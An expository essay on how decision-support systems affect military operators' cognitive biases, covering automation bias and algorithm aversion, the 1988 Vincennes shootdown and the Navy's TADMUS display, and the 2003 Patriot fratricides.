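# Reducing human cognitive biases through the design of AI systems used by military operators

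## Human bias with and without a machine's advice

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement that people facing the same kind of problem make in the same direction, often enough for researchers to predict it. Here, "operator" means anyone in a military chain, including analysts and commanders, who uses a system's output to identify, assess, plan or decide. Operators have many occasions for biased judgement because they work with incomplete data and little time, sometimes against an enemy who is trying to deceive them. Armed forces increasingly give them decision-support systems, which are software that organises data or recommends an answer the operator can accept or reject. Designers can try to build these systems to reduce users' errors in judgement, but they can also unintentionally lead users into mistakes they would not have made alone.

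### Errors people make unaided

Most people don't estimate probabilities and weigh possible losses the way a statistician would. They rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that sometimes produce biases. *Implications of Modern Decision Science for Military Decision-Support Systems* (Davis, Kulick and Egner, 2005) calls these shortcuts "usually quite valuable". One common shortcut is to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This works because frequent events are easier to remember, but it fails when an example is memorable for some other reason. In *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Kulick and Davis (2003) describe an air commander whose recent anti-tank sorties hit decoys. That commander will probably overestimate how often the enemy uses decoys.

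Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and weigh evidence so that it supports what one already believes. Suppose a radar operator on a warship has heard at the morning briefing that an enemy aircraft may come from the north. At noon a contact appears in the north. The operator takes it for the enemy, correctly notes that its speed fits, and stops there without checking the list of friendly patrol flights, one of which is due back from that direction.

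Framing is the effect of wording or presentation on a choice when the facts stay the same. A captain may fire if the radar operator reports a 90 per cent chance that the contact is hostile, but wait if the operator reports one chance in ten that it is friendly.

Base-rate neglect (failing to consider how common something is) is easier to quantify. Kulick and Davis recount an experiment in which researchers told health professionals that a disease affects one person in a thousand and that the test for it has a 5 per cent false-positive rate. Nearly half answered that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has a 95 per cent chance of being ill. The right answer is about 2 per cent, because among a thousand people the test flags the one who is ill and roughly fifty who are well. A commander who learns that encrypted radio traffic is coming from a hospital faces the same kind of problem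 if the enemy has rarely hidden its communications in hospitals.

Researchers disagree about how far such findings apply to military work. Those in the "naturalistic" school, who study experts in their usual surroundings, hold that shortcuts mostly serve people well and that laboratory puzzles exaggerate the harm. On that view, a designer who suppresses a shortcut may also suppress skill. Kulick and Davis accept that biases can do harm, but warn against assuming that a particular bias matters in a setting until someone has observed it there. Generals have little time for experiments, and in 2003 Kulick and Davis found that nearly all the empirical work on military decisions concerned the tactical level, including a large naval programme that followed the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an airliner.

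### Errors that come with advice

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the machine. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it.

Suppose the radar operator now has a system that classifies contacts. If the system marks the returning patrol aircraft as hostile and the operator accepts this, even though the flight list on the desk would refute it, the operator has made a commission error. An omission error occurs if a real attacker approaches without setting off an alert and the operator, used to waiting for alerts, does not notice. Complacency, a related term, means checking the system, or the raw data behind it, less often or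 less carefully than the risk of failure requires.

Both errors can occur with simple software. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, which relied on a faulty accounting system and wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was defective.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, when they reject machine advice that is right or more reliable than their own judgement. Experiments often measure it as the rejection of correct advice, which is a looser standard because an operator can have good reasons to doubt an answer that later proves correct. Algorithm aversion may be the more common error. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues in which under-reliance on AI was more frequent than over-reliance, though context made a large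 difference.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. What they call the traditional way of scoring such experiments yields four outcomes:

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance, which experiments often call algorithm aversion |
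| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, a commission error | Appropriate rejection |

Omission errors fit the table only if one treats the absence of an alert as advice that nothing is wrong.

Calibrated reliance means following the machine when it is likely to be right and overruling it when it is likely to be wrong. Operators who do this will mostly fall in the top left and bottom right cells. Suspicion alone does not produce calibrated reliance, because it moves operators from left to right in both rows, so they make fewer commission errors but reject more good advice. Greater trust has the opposite effect, and explanations from the AI can increase trust in this way. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which such explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether these were right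 or wrong. The paper concludes that a test must measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

The table's "follows" column also includes operators who had already decided that the contact was friendly before they saw the machine agree, and who therefore did not rely on it. For this reason, most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed ask for the person's own answer before showing the advice. When that answer differs from the advice, the final decision shows whether the person could tell good advice from bad.

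### Why checking lapses

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave the best-known explanation of complacency and automation bias, tracing both to how people distribute their attention. An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything. If a machine handles one of them and is usually right, it makes sense to attend to the others, and for a long time this does no harm. Each uneventful hour gives the operator another reason to check less, until they no longer have the information that would expose a mistake. When the machine does fail, the operator acts on the wrong output or overlooks a problem that the machine did not detect.

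In the experiments behind this account, operators became complacent when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Some participants followed the aid even after looking at a reading that contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey infer that people can stop attending to a display's meaning while still looking at it.

Their conclusions about remedies were discouraging. Automation bias occurs in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. Practice alone does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, though training might still reduce it. If the cause lies in how much operators have to attend to, telling them to be careful does not remove it, which is a reason to look at the design of the system instead.

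*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments by who took part and what they did. Five of the studies that found automation bias had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Where domain experts did work resembling their own, three studies found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. The survey attributes this difference to many participants in earlier experiments having no incentive to review the advice properly. These findings do not contradict Parasuraman and Manzey, who argued that experts are susceptible but did not claim that they are as susceptible as everyone else. However, experiments with the public cannot establish how large the problem is among trained operators, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's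 review used novices.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis, and its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish the influence of the user, the system's design, and the organisation's rules and training. Interface design is therefore only one influence on an operator, and a unit's procedures can strengthen or cancel its effect.

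### Two meanings of "reducing bias"

As early as 2003, Kulick and Davis wrote, "Decision support systems can mitigate some biases, but often introduce others." A system can correct a bias that operators already have and still create a new one, or it can avoid creating a new bias and leave the old one uncorrected. Kulick and Davis noted that people use the word "debiasing" for both aims.

The proposed corrections are modest. For example, suppose tests have shown that a new bomb lands within five metres of its target 85 per cent of the time, whichever of two aircraft types carries it. On the first day, one type achieves 80 per cent and the other 90. The commander assigns the next day's mission to the second type and expects another 90 per cent. A system that tracked the results could warn that a difference of this size is probably due to chance.

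In other examples, software causes or reinforces an error. A database that operators search with their own queries can strengthen confirmation bias, because they will look for what they expect to find. A campaign model that predicts aircraft losses of 3.04, 3.41 and 2.93 for three plans may persuade a commander that there is nothing more to learn, whereas "about 3" would have prompted a request for better data. In the most serious invented case, a commander receives a report of three men in tan uniforms in a white Jeep with a black roof. The software calculates a high likelihood that they are three wanted officials, even though most of the cars in the area match the description, and the commander sends an armed drone.

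A remedy for one bias can also introduce another. Several researchers have proposed presenting probabilities as frequencies, so that "a 20 per cent chance" of finding chemical weapons in a bunker becomes "two times out of ten". Participants gave the right answer when experimenters reworded the medical problem this way, though other researchers dispute that result. But the new wording can suggest that somebody has inspected ten such bunkers, when the figure is only an analyst's estimate. Kulick and Davis also report that making people consider alternatives has at best reduced hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the outcome all along, and has sometimes made the bias worse.

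To find out whether a system corrects an existing bias, researchers have to compare operators who have the system with operators who do not. They can find out whether it adds a new bias only by observing what its users do when it is wrong. A trial in which the system is always right can therefore test only whether it corrects an existing bias.

### The argument over battlefield aids

Military ethicists disagree about which effect will dominate in combat. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, Australian Army Journal, 2026) presents the case for each side and then tests an assumption they share.

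Optimists expect software that detects and classifies objects to help soldiers tell combatants from civilians quickly enough to be useful. They also say that soldiers behave better with proper support, and contrast this with the poorly equipped Dutch troops assigned to protect civilians at Srebrenica.

Pessimists expect operators to accept wrong outputs, partly out of automation bias and partly because of what the article calls moral buffering. Operators who follow a machine can share the blame with it, or with the superiors who chose it, which gives them a motive to defer. This mechanism differs from the one Parasuraman and Manzey describe. Reducing an operator's workload might restore attention, but it would not remove the wish to avoid guilt. Pessimists also fear "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave hard choices to machines gradually lose the ability to make them.

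Optimists and pessimists both assume that soldiers will act on what the software shows them, which is the "follows" column of the table. Optimists are thinking of cases where the advice is right, and pessimists of cases where it is wrong.

In August and September 2024, the researchers tested that assumption on 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each. Their orders were to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. In one series of clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated Athena AI, a commercial recognition system, and some of the labels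 were wrong.

The labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees chose correctly, but what the person was carrying did. In the cabin clips, trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the object was a camera. The correct decision there was to hold fire, so the mistake was to shoot someone who was unarmed. The experiment found no sign that the labels corrected this error, which people made unaided and which is the kind optimists hope such labels will correct.

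That does not show that labels have no effect. The standard errors on the label estimates ranged from 0.21 to 0.43, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, though hardly one as large as that of the rifle or camera, whose coefficient was about 1.7. The researchers had told the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar technology. Another possible explanation, from the attentional account, is that the trainees had no other task competing for their attention.

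*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longer report on the experiment, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which operators feel confident in what they can see. The finding therefore does not cover radar operators, who have only a symbol on a screen to go by.

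## The US Navy's display for ship commanders after the Vincennes shootdown

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's radar had measured the plane's height and course correctly throughout the flight, but the officers in charge believed that an Iranian fighter was descending towards them. The Navy then funded researchers to design a display that would make such mistakes less likely. The researchers tested a prototype on experienced officers, whom most experiments on machine advice leave out.

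### What happened on 3 July 1988

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry and compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which combines radar, computers and displays (*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988).

When the airliner took off at 06:47 GMT, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, where civil and military aircraft share an airfield, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The crew also knew that in May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark after its captain decided not to fire on it.

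Three minutes into the flight, the sailor supervising identification saw a transponder reply in a military code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was sending only a different code, one that civil aircraft use. The supervisor's console read replies from one area at a time, and the supervisor had to move that area by hand to follow an aircraft but had left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far. The supervisor announced an F-14 over the internal circuit, and another operator put that label on the large screens in front of the captain. One officer jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the crew kept treating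 the contact as an F-14.

Rogers had intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off. At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who relayed data on contacts, began to report that the aircraft was losing height, though it was at about 11,000 feet and still climbing. Rogers fired when it was 10 miles away, at 12,950 feet. Afterwards the ship reported that the target had been at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. The tapes show that it was flying at about 380 knots and did not descend before the missiles hit. Thirty-three seconds after the first hit, the airliner fell through 7,800 feet. The crew's version reached Washington. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first described the plane as diving and outside its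 normal air corridor.

### Did the crew cling to a belief or reject the machine?

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the inquiry attributed the reports of a descent to "scenario fulfillment". In their view, the coordinator was convinced that the contact was an attacking F-14 and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. This resembles confirmation bias but goes further, because the coordinator reported the opposite of a contrary figure rather than just overlooking it. Rogers's main adviser on air defence then passed on the report without checking the readout on the console in front of him, which would have shown a climb. He testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

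The same events can also look like algorithm aversion, the reverse of automation bias. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

"Rejected" is too strong a word. Aegis gave no advice about what the aircraft was, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. The air-defence adviser never looked at the system's figure, so he didn't weigh it against his colleague's. The F-14 label came from a machine reading that the crew attached to the wrong aircraft and did not question. The evidence fits a crew that settled on an answer early and stopped consulting the data that would have overturned it.

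The equipment made that easy. The large screens could not show altitude, so an officer who wanted it had to select the aircraft and read a number from a small text display. To learn whether the plane was climbing, the officer had to remember the previous number and subtract. Rogers had his own screen set to the gunboats, and he decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible air threat.

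Some explanations of the altitude reports do not involve cognitive bias. Fogarty thought that the coordinator might have called out only the falling range and that listeners mistook it for altitude. *The Vincennes Incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995) examines whether the crew mixed up track numbers, the labels that the computer assigns to contacts. The airliner first appeared as track 4474 and then became 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds. By then that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed that the crew later reported for the airliner. If such a mix-up caused the error, clearer labels might have prevented it without changing how anyone reasoned.

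The senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's findings also disagreed about whether the true altitude would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought altitude alone was unlikely to have changed the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the next nine miles. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, judged the contact harmless based on its distance from his ship, the absence of radar emissions, past experience and what an F-14 could do against ships. But he was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading for him.

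### How officers decide, and where they fail

Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a change to make the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft. Crowe asked for more "human engineering" of the displays. The Navy also began a broader programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which the Office of Naval Research sponsored. TADMUS's display work focused on a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, the two people who decide whether to fire.

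The programme took its theory from the naturalistic school of decision research. *Principles for Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) contrasts this school with classical decision theory, in which a person lists the options, scores each on several weighted criteria and picks the highest total. An officer with three minutes to decide has no time for this. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, experienced people recognise a situation as a familiar type and recall a response that has worked before. If there is time, they imagine carrying it out and look for problems. When the facts are incomplete or contradict one another, recognition fails and people build a story that explains them. Researchers had described this second strategy, called story generation, in jurors, who arrange trial evidence into a narrative and choose the verdict that fits it.

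An earlier study by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller had identified 183 decisions in 14 real incidents involving Aegis cruisers. Of these, 103 were judgements about what was going on. Officers made about 87 per cent of those judgements by recognising the situation and the rest by building a story to explain events. They compared several courses of action in only about 5 per cent of their decisions about what to do.

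To find out where officers made errors, the researchers ran six pairs of experienced officers through four simulated air-defence scenarios, using imitations of existing shipboard displays. Each scenario lasted about 25 minutes and contained 11 to 14 contacts that mattered, among many that did not. The teams averaged 14 tactically significant errors, ranging from nine to 22, and carried out only half the actions their rules of engagement required. Most errors were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures when an aircraft came within firing range. In two cases officers engaged an aircraft without first taking the required steps to identify or warn it.

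*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) traces many of these failures to memory. Officers recalled track 7003 as 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or attributed one contact's actions to another. The paper also describes two biases. Officers kept their first threat assessment throughout a scenario, regardless of new information, and they judged contacts by things other than the contacts' behaviour, such as old intelligence or the outcome of an unrelated event.

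Morrison and colleagues call the former a framing error and give the latter as an example of confirmation bias. Clinging to a first assessment is more usually classed as a form of confirmation bias, not framing. The published error counts are sorted by the action that an officer missed or got wrong, so they do not show how often either bias was the cause. A separate 1993 experiment by Barnett, Perrin and Walrath provides better evidence that naval officers are prone to confirmation bias. It tested personnel experienced in air defence on their normal duties and found strong signs of the bias.

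### A display that leaves the judgement to officers

The designers decided that their decision-support system should "support rather than aid (automate)" decisions, a different balance from the one the Army chose for its Patriot missile batteries. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, 1996) explains the choice by distinguishing command displays, which show users what to do, from status displays, which show them what is known. A careful officer given only the command "engage" would have to work out the reasons for it before obeying. Officers who tried early versions also wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

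The prototype went beyond displaying status information by ranking contacts by priority and labelling each one a threat, a non-threat or unknown. The officers could see the grounds for a label, but they still received the system's assessment.

Several parts of the screen reduced how much officers had to remember. The Track Profile plotted an aircraft's height against its distance from the ship and replayed its path, so a climb appeared as a rising line. It also showed the weapon ranges of both the aircraft and the ship. The Response Manager showed each action required by the ship's orders as a bar running from the earliest to the latest point at which it would work, with colours marking the actions already done. The Track Summary showed current figures such as speed and altitude. A priority list with alerts covered every contact that needed attention, to keep officers from fixating on one.

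The remaining two parts were for identifying contacts. Comparison to Norms used coloured squares to show which of a contact's features fitted a typical threat. Basis for Assessment was the part the designers expected to reduce confirmation bias. For any assessment of a contact, it listed the evidence for and against, what was unknown, and the assumptions an officer had to accept to believe the assessment. Software for intelligence analysts uses a similar layout to compare competing hypotheses.

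Take an invented contact, track 7022, which is flying towards the ship at 14,000 feet. Officers usually regard aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and those below 10,000 as more suspicious, so its altitude settles nothing. It took off from an airfield that airliners and fighters share, and it has not answered radio warnings. Its transponder code is civilian, and it is climbing steadily inside an air corridor. Basis for Assessment would organise these facts roughly as follows:

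| | If 7022 is a threat | If 7022 is not a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence for** | Heading for the ship; silent; airfield used by fighters | Civilian code; steady climb; inside an air corridor |
| **Evidence against** | Civilian code; steady climb; inside an air corridor | Heading for the ship; silent; airfield used by fighters |
| **Unknown** | Type of aircraft; whether it is armed | Type of aircraft; whether it is armed |
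| **Assumptions** | It carries a weapon that can hit a ship; the pilot hears the warnings and ignores them; the code is a disguise | The pilot is not listening on the warning frequency; the route happens to pass over the ship |

An officer who has already decided that 7022 is a fighter will notice its heading and silence, but the "threat" column also shows that this belief depends on three unconfirmed assumptions. The silence is weaker evidence than it seemed, because it counts against the pilot only if the pilot can hear the warnings. Morrison and colleagues suggest testing an assumption by sending a friendly aircraft to see whether the contact is armed. The Vincennes had no fighter patrol in a position to do this, so even with this display, her officers could not have made that check.

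The designers had some direct evidence that such a layout could work. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Tolcott and Marvin, in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions reduced confirmation bias in Army intelligence analysts.

The module showed the data behind the machine's assessment, so an officer could start from that assessment instead of a hunch and might defend it just as stubbornly. The module also allowed only a fixed set of conclusions and assumed that each item of data supported one of them. An explanation outside the set, such as a transponder reply from a different aircraft, would not have appeared as a conclusion.

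If, as in the theory, officers recognise most situations and build stories to explain only a few, the part of the display meant to counter bias supports the strategy they use least. The other parts speed up recognition, but in 1988 the crew went wrong by quickly recognising an "F-14 attack". The designers could reply that the crew recognised the wrong pattern because they had the wrong facts, and that seeing the aircraft climb would have suggested an airliner. That is plausible for the altitude error, but the display would not have helped an adviser who did not look at his console, unless it was so much easier to read that he glanced at it anyway.

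### The experiment with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the display on eight expert teams in a simulated combat information centre, the room from which a ship's officers direct a battle. Each team played four peacekeeping scenarios with many contacts, little time and much ambiguity. In two scenarios the commanding officer and tactical action officer had the new display beside their usual ones, and in the other two they had only the usual ones. Because every team worked under both conditions, differences in skill between teams could not explain the results. The researchers systematically varied the order of scenarios and conditions so that practice would not favour either condition. All teams trained on both sets of equipment and ran two practice scenarios beforehand.

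During the 32 runs, the researchers asked the officers at set moments which contacts mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Another group of experts used the rules of engagement to score whether teams warned threatening aircraft, illuminated them with radar and took defensive action in time. The researchers also recorded and classified the teams' conversation. They counted a difference as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in 20 (p < .05).

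| Measure | Result with the display |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway | Significantly more (p < .05) |
| Critical contacts identified late | About the same |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more likely (p < .05) |
| Warnings and radar illumination | No difference |
| Exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer (t(15) = 2.16, p < .05) |
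| Discussion of a contact's likely behaviour or intent | No difference |
| Share of conversation about critical contacts | Slightly higher, not significant (t(15) = 0.96) |

The gain in awareness came early in a scenario, when a commander still has several options. By the end, the dangerous contacts had probably become obvious to everyone. Team members also asked one another for basic data less often, which suggests that they were reading it from the display. The t-tests had 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 paired comparisons from eight teams. Some comparisons therefore came from the same team and were not fully independent, so the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence for fewer exchanges.

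Two of the researchers' predictions failed. They expected better-informed officers to delay provocative steps such as warnings and illumination, but found no difference in how many they took. Several of the experts replied that these steps are poor measures near a coast, where a commander may have good reason to avoid them. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after the results were known. The researchers also thought teams might use the time they saved on data to discuss what a contact intended. The teams did not, though officers might have considered the question silently.

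Officers liked the display, rating its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its usability at 4.16 out of 5. Observers checked once a minute and found officers attending to it 66 per cent of the time. Officers mostly used the upper half, which held the Track Summary, Track Profile and Response Manager. They said that Basis for Assessment, in the lower half, helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read it.

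None of this measures confirmation bias. The researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately, so the gains could have come entirely from the Track Profile and the other memory aids. Morrison and colleagues nevertheless write that Basis for Assessment makes mistaken attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft less likely, based on its design and the high ratings officers gave it for avoiding such attacks. To test for confirmation bias directly, the researchers would have had to give officers a wrong first impression, show them contrary evidence, and compare how many changed their minds with and without the module.

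The scoring also favoured officers who defended the ship sooner against real threats, which the captain of the Stark had failed to do. The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake by attacking a harmless aircraft, but Morrison and colleagues do not report how often officers did this in the experiment. A display that made officers quicker to see danger, real or not, could therefore have improved the score for defensive action. The unchanged number of warnings and illuminations is weak evidence against this. Morrison and colleagues also do not report what officers did when the display's threat label was wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether the display introduced automation bias.

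### What became of the display

The team used the officers' comments to build a second version, DSS-2. It added a map, which the officers had asked for, kept Basis for Assessment, and dropped Comparison to Norms, which the officers had neither liked nor used as intended.

Schmorrow (1998), in *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Decision Support System*, set three targets for the new version, DSS-2. Users should complete 90 per cent of a set of tasks, rate the system at least "somewhat easy" to use, and be at least "somewhat satisfied" with it. DSS-2 met the satisfaction target but missed the other two. All the participants said they enjoyed working with it. People can evidently approve of a display they have trouble using, which is a reason not to rely on officers' ratings as evidence for the Basis for Assessment module. The study's ratings of individual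 components did not include that module.

Morrison, Marshall and colleagues tracked officers' eye movements to learn which parts of the display they used, and presented preliminary data in *Tactical Decision Making Environments*. Eye tracking can show whether an officer ever looked at the evidence against an assessment, but not whether the officer took it in.

The programme's last experiment combined the display with training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. Four teams in each group had finished by then, and the researchers were still analysing the data. This comparison could not separate the effect of the display from that of several hours of instruction. Another five teams had used the display without the training, mainly to refine the procedure. The researchers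 planned to measure the speed and accuracy of decisions, threat priorities, teamwork, workload and eye movements, but none of these measures was designed to score whether officers gave up a mistaken first assessment.

In 1998 DSS-2 was still a prototype, and Schmorrow expected a formal test aboard a ship the following year. Johnston and colleagues report instead that components of the display were being transferred to the Multi-Modal Watchstation, an experimental console meant to let a smaller team run a ship's air defence. They mention no warship that had the display in service.

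## Patriot batteries, missile retargeting and how much the machine decides

The Navy's designers wanted officers to judge for themselves. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defense system, can find a target, classify it and fire without anyone pressing a button. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Official advisers then urged the Army to give operators more control. Whether that would reduce automation bias, and with what drawbacks, depends on how much of the decision the machine makes and what the operator can still check.

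### Consent and veto

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At the first level, a person does everything. At the next three, the computer lists the options, narrows them down or recommends one. At the fifth, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at the sixth, it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From the seventh up, it acts without waiting for approval or a veto, and at the tenth it ignores people entirely.

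Moving from consent to veto changes what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted or unsure, a system that requires consent holds fire and may let a real missile through, while a system that fires unless vetoed shoots and may destroy a friendly aircraft.

Patriot offers both arrangements, and so does the Navy's Aegis. Kahn and colleagues match their modes roughly as follows:

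| What the machine does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Shows radar tracks for a person to identify | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels tracks as friend, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine |
| Picks out threats for a person to engage | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special |

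In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded air, where misidentification is more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its official guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to manage each step, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

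### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the shooting down of the aircraft. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the Tornado displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight at them. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, a system called IFF (identification friend or foe), but the Tornado did not answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard.

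According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's display shows the computers' conclusions as icons. The computers based their conclusion in this case on the aircraft's flight profile and other characteristics. The programmed criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

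The crew could check very little. Their encrypted IFF equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery did not have the codes loaded for the unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

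The computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the characteristics for recognising hostile missiles. The silent transponder must have seemed to confirm the symbol, but anyone who treated the two as separate evidence was counting the silence twice. A useful check would have needed information the computer had not already used, such as a flight plan or radar data from another unit.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British board put it at about a minute, and found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. An interface could help an operator who has a minute by showing what evidence is missing, but an operator with ten seconds can do little more than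 accept or refuse.

Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The Tornado shootdown appears to be one of these, since the crew launched the missile according to the British account. If so, requiring human consent did not prevent the shootdown. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its mode.

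### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts US Central Command's findings about two Navy F/A-18s that were flying back to their carrier past Karbala in central Iraq on 2 April. One battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the command centre marked the track as one. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made all three teams more confident.

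Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with radar, and two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement with a different kind of sensor would have been. The teams' growing certainty resembles confirmation bias, but it began with a machine's error. A display that showed where each report came from might have made them less certain.

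Accounts also differ on who decided to fire. According to the Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the centre's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker was searching for a missile that did not exist, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, said the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits either version.

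If Hawley is right, the improvised safeguard failed because the order that made the launchers ready also gave consent to fire. Putting them on standby had looked like a way to require that consent. Separate controls would have let the director ready the launchers without consenting to fire. Another weakness was that the automatic mode applied to ballistic missiles, so the computer's classification helped determine whether a person had to approve the shot. When the computer wrongly reported a ballistic missile, it removed the check on that error.

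### Rare missiles in a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none caused damage. But in the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

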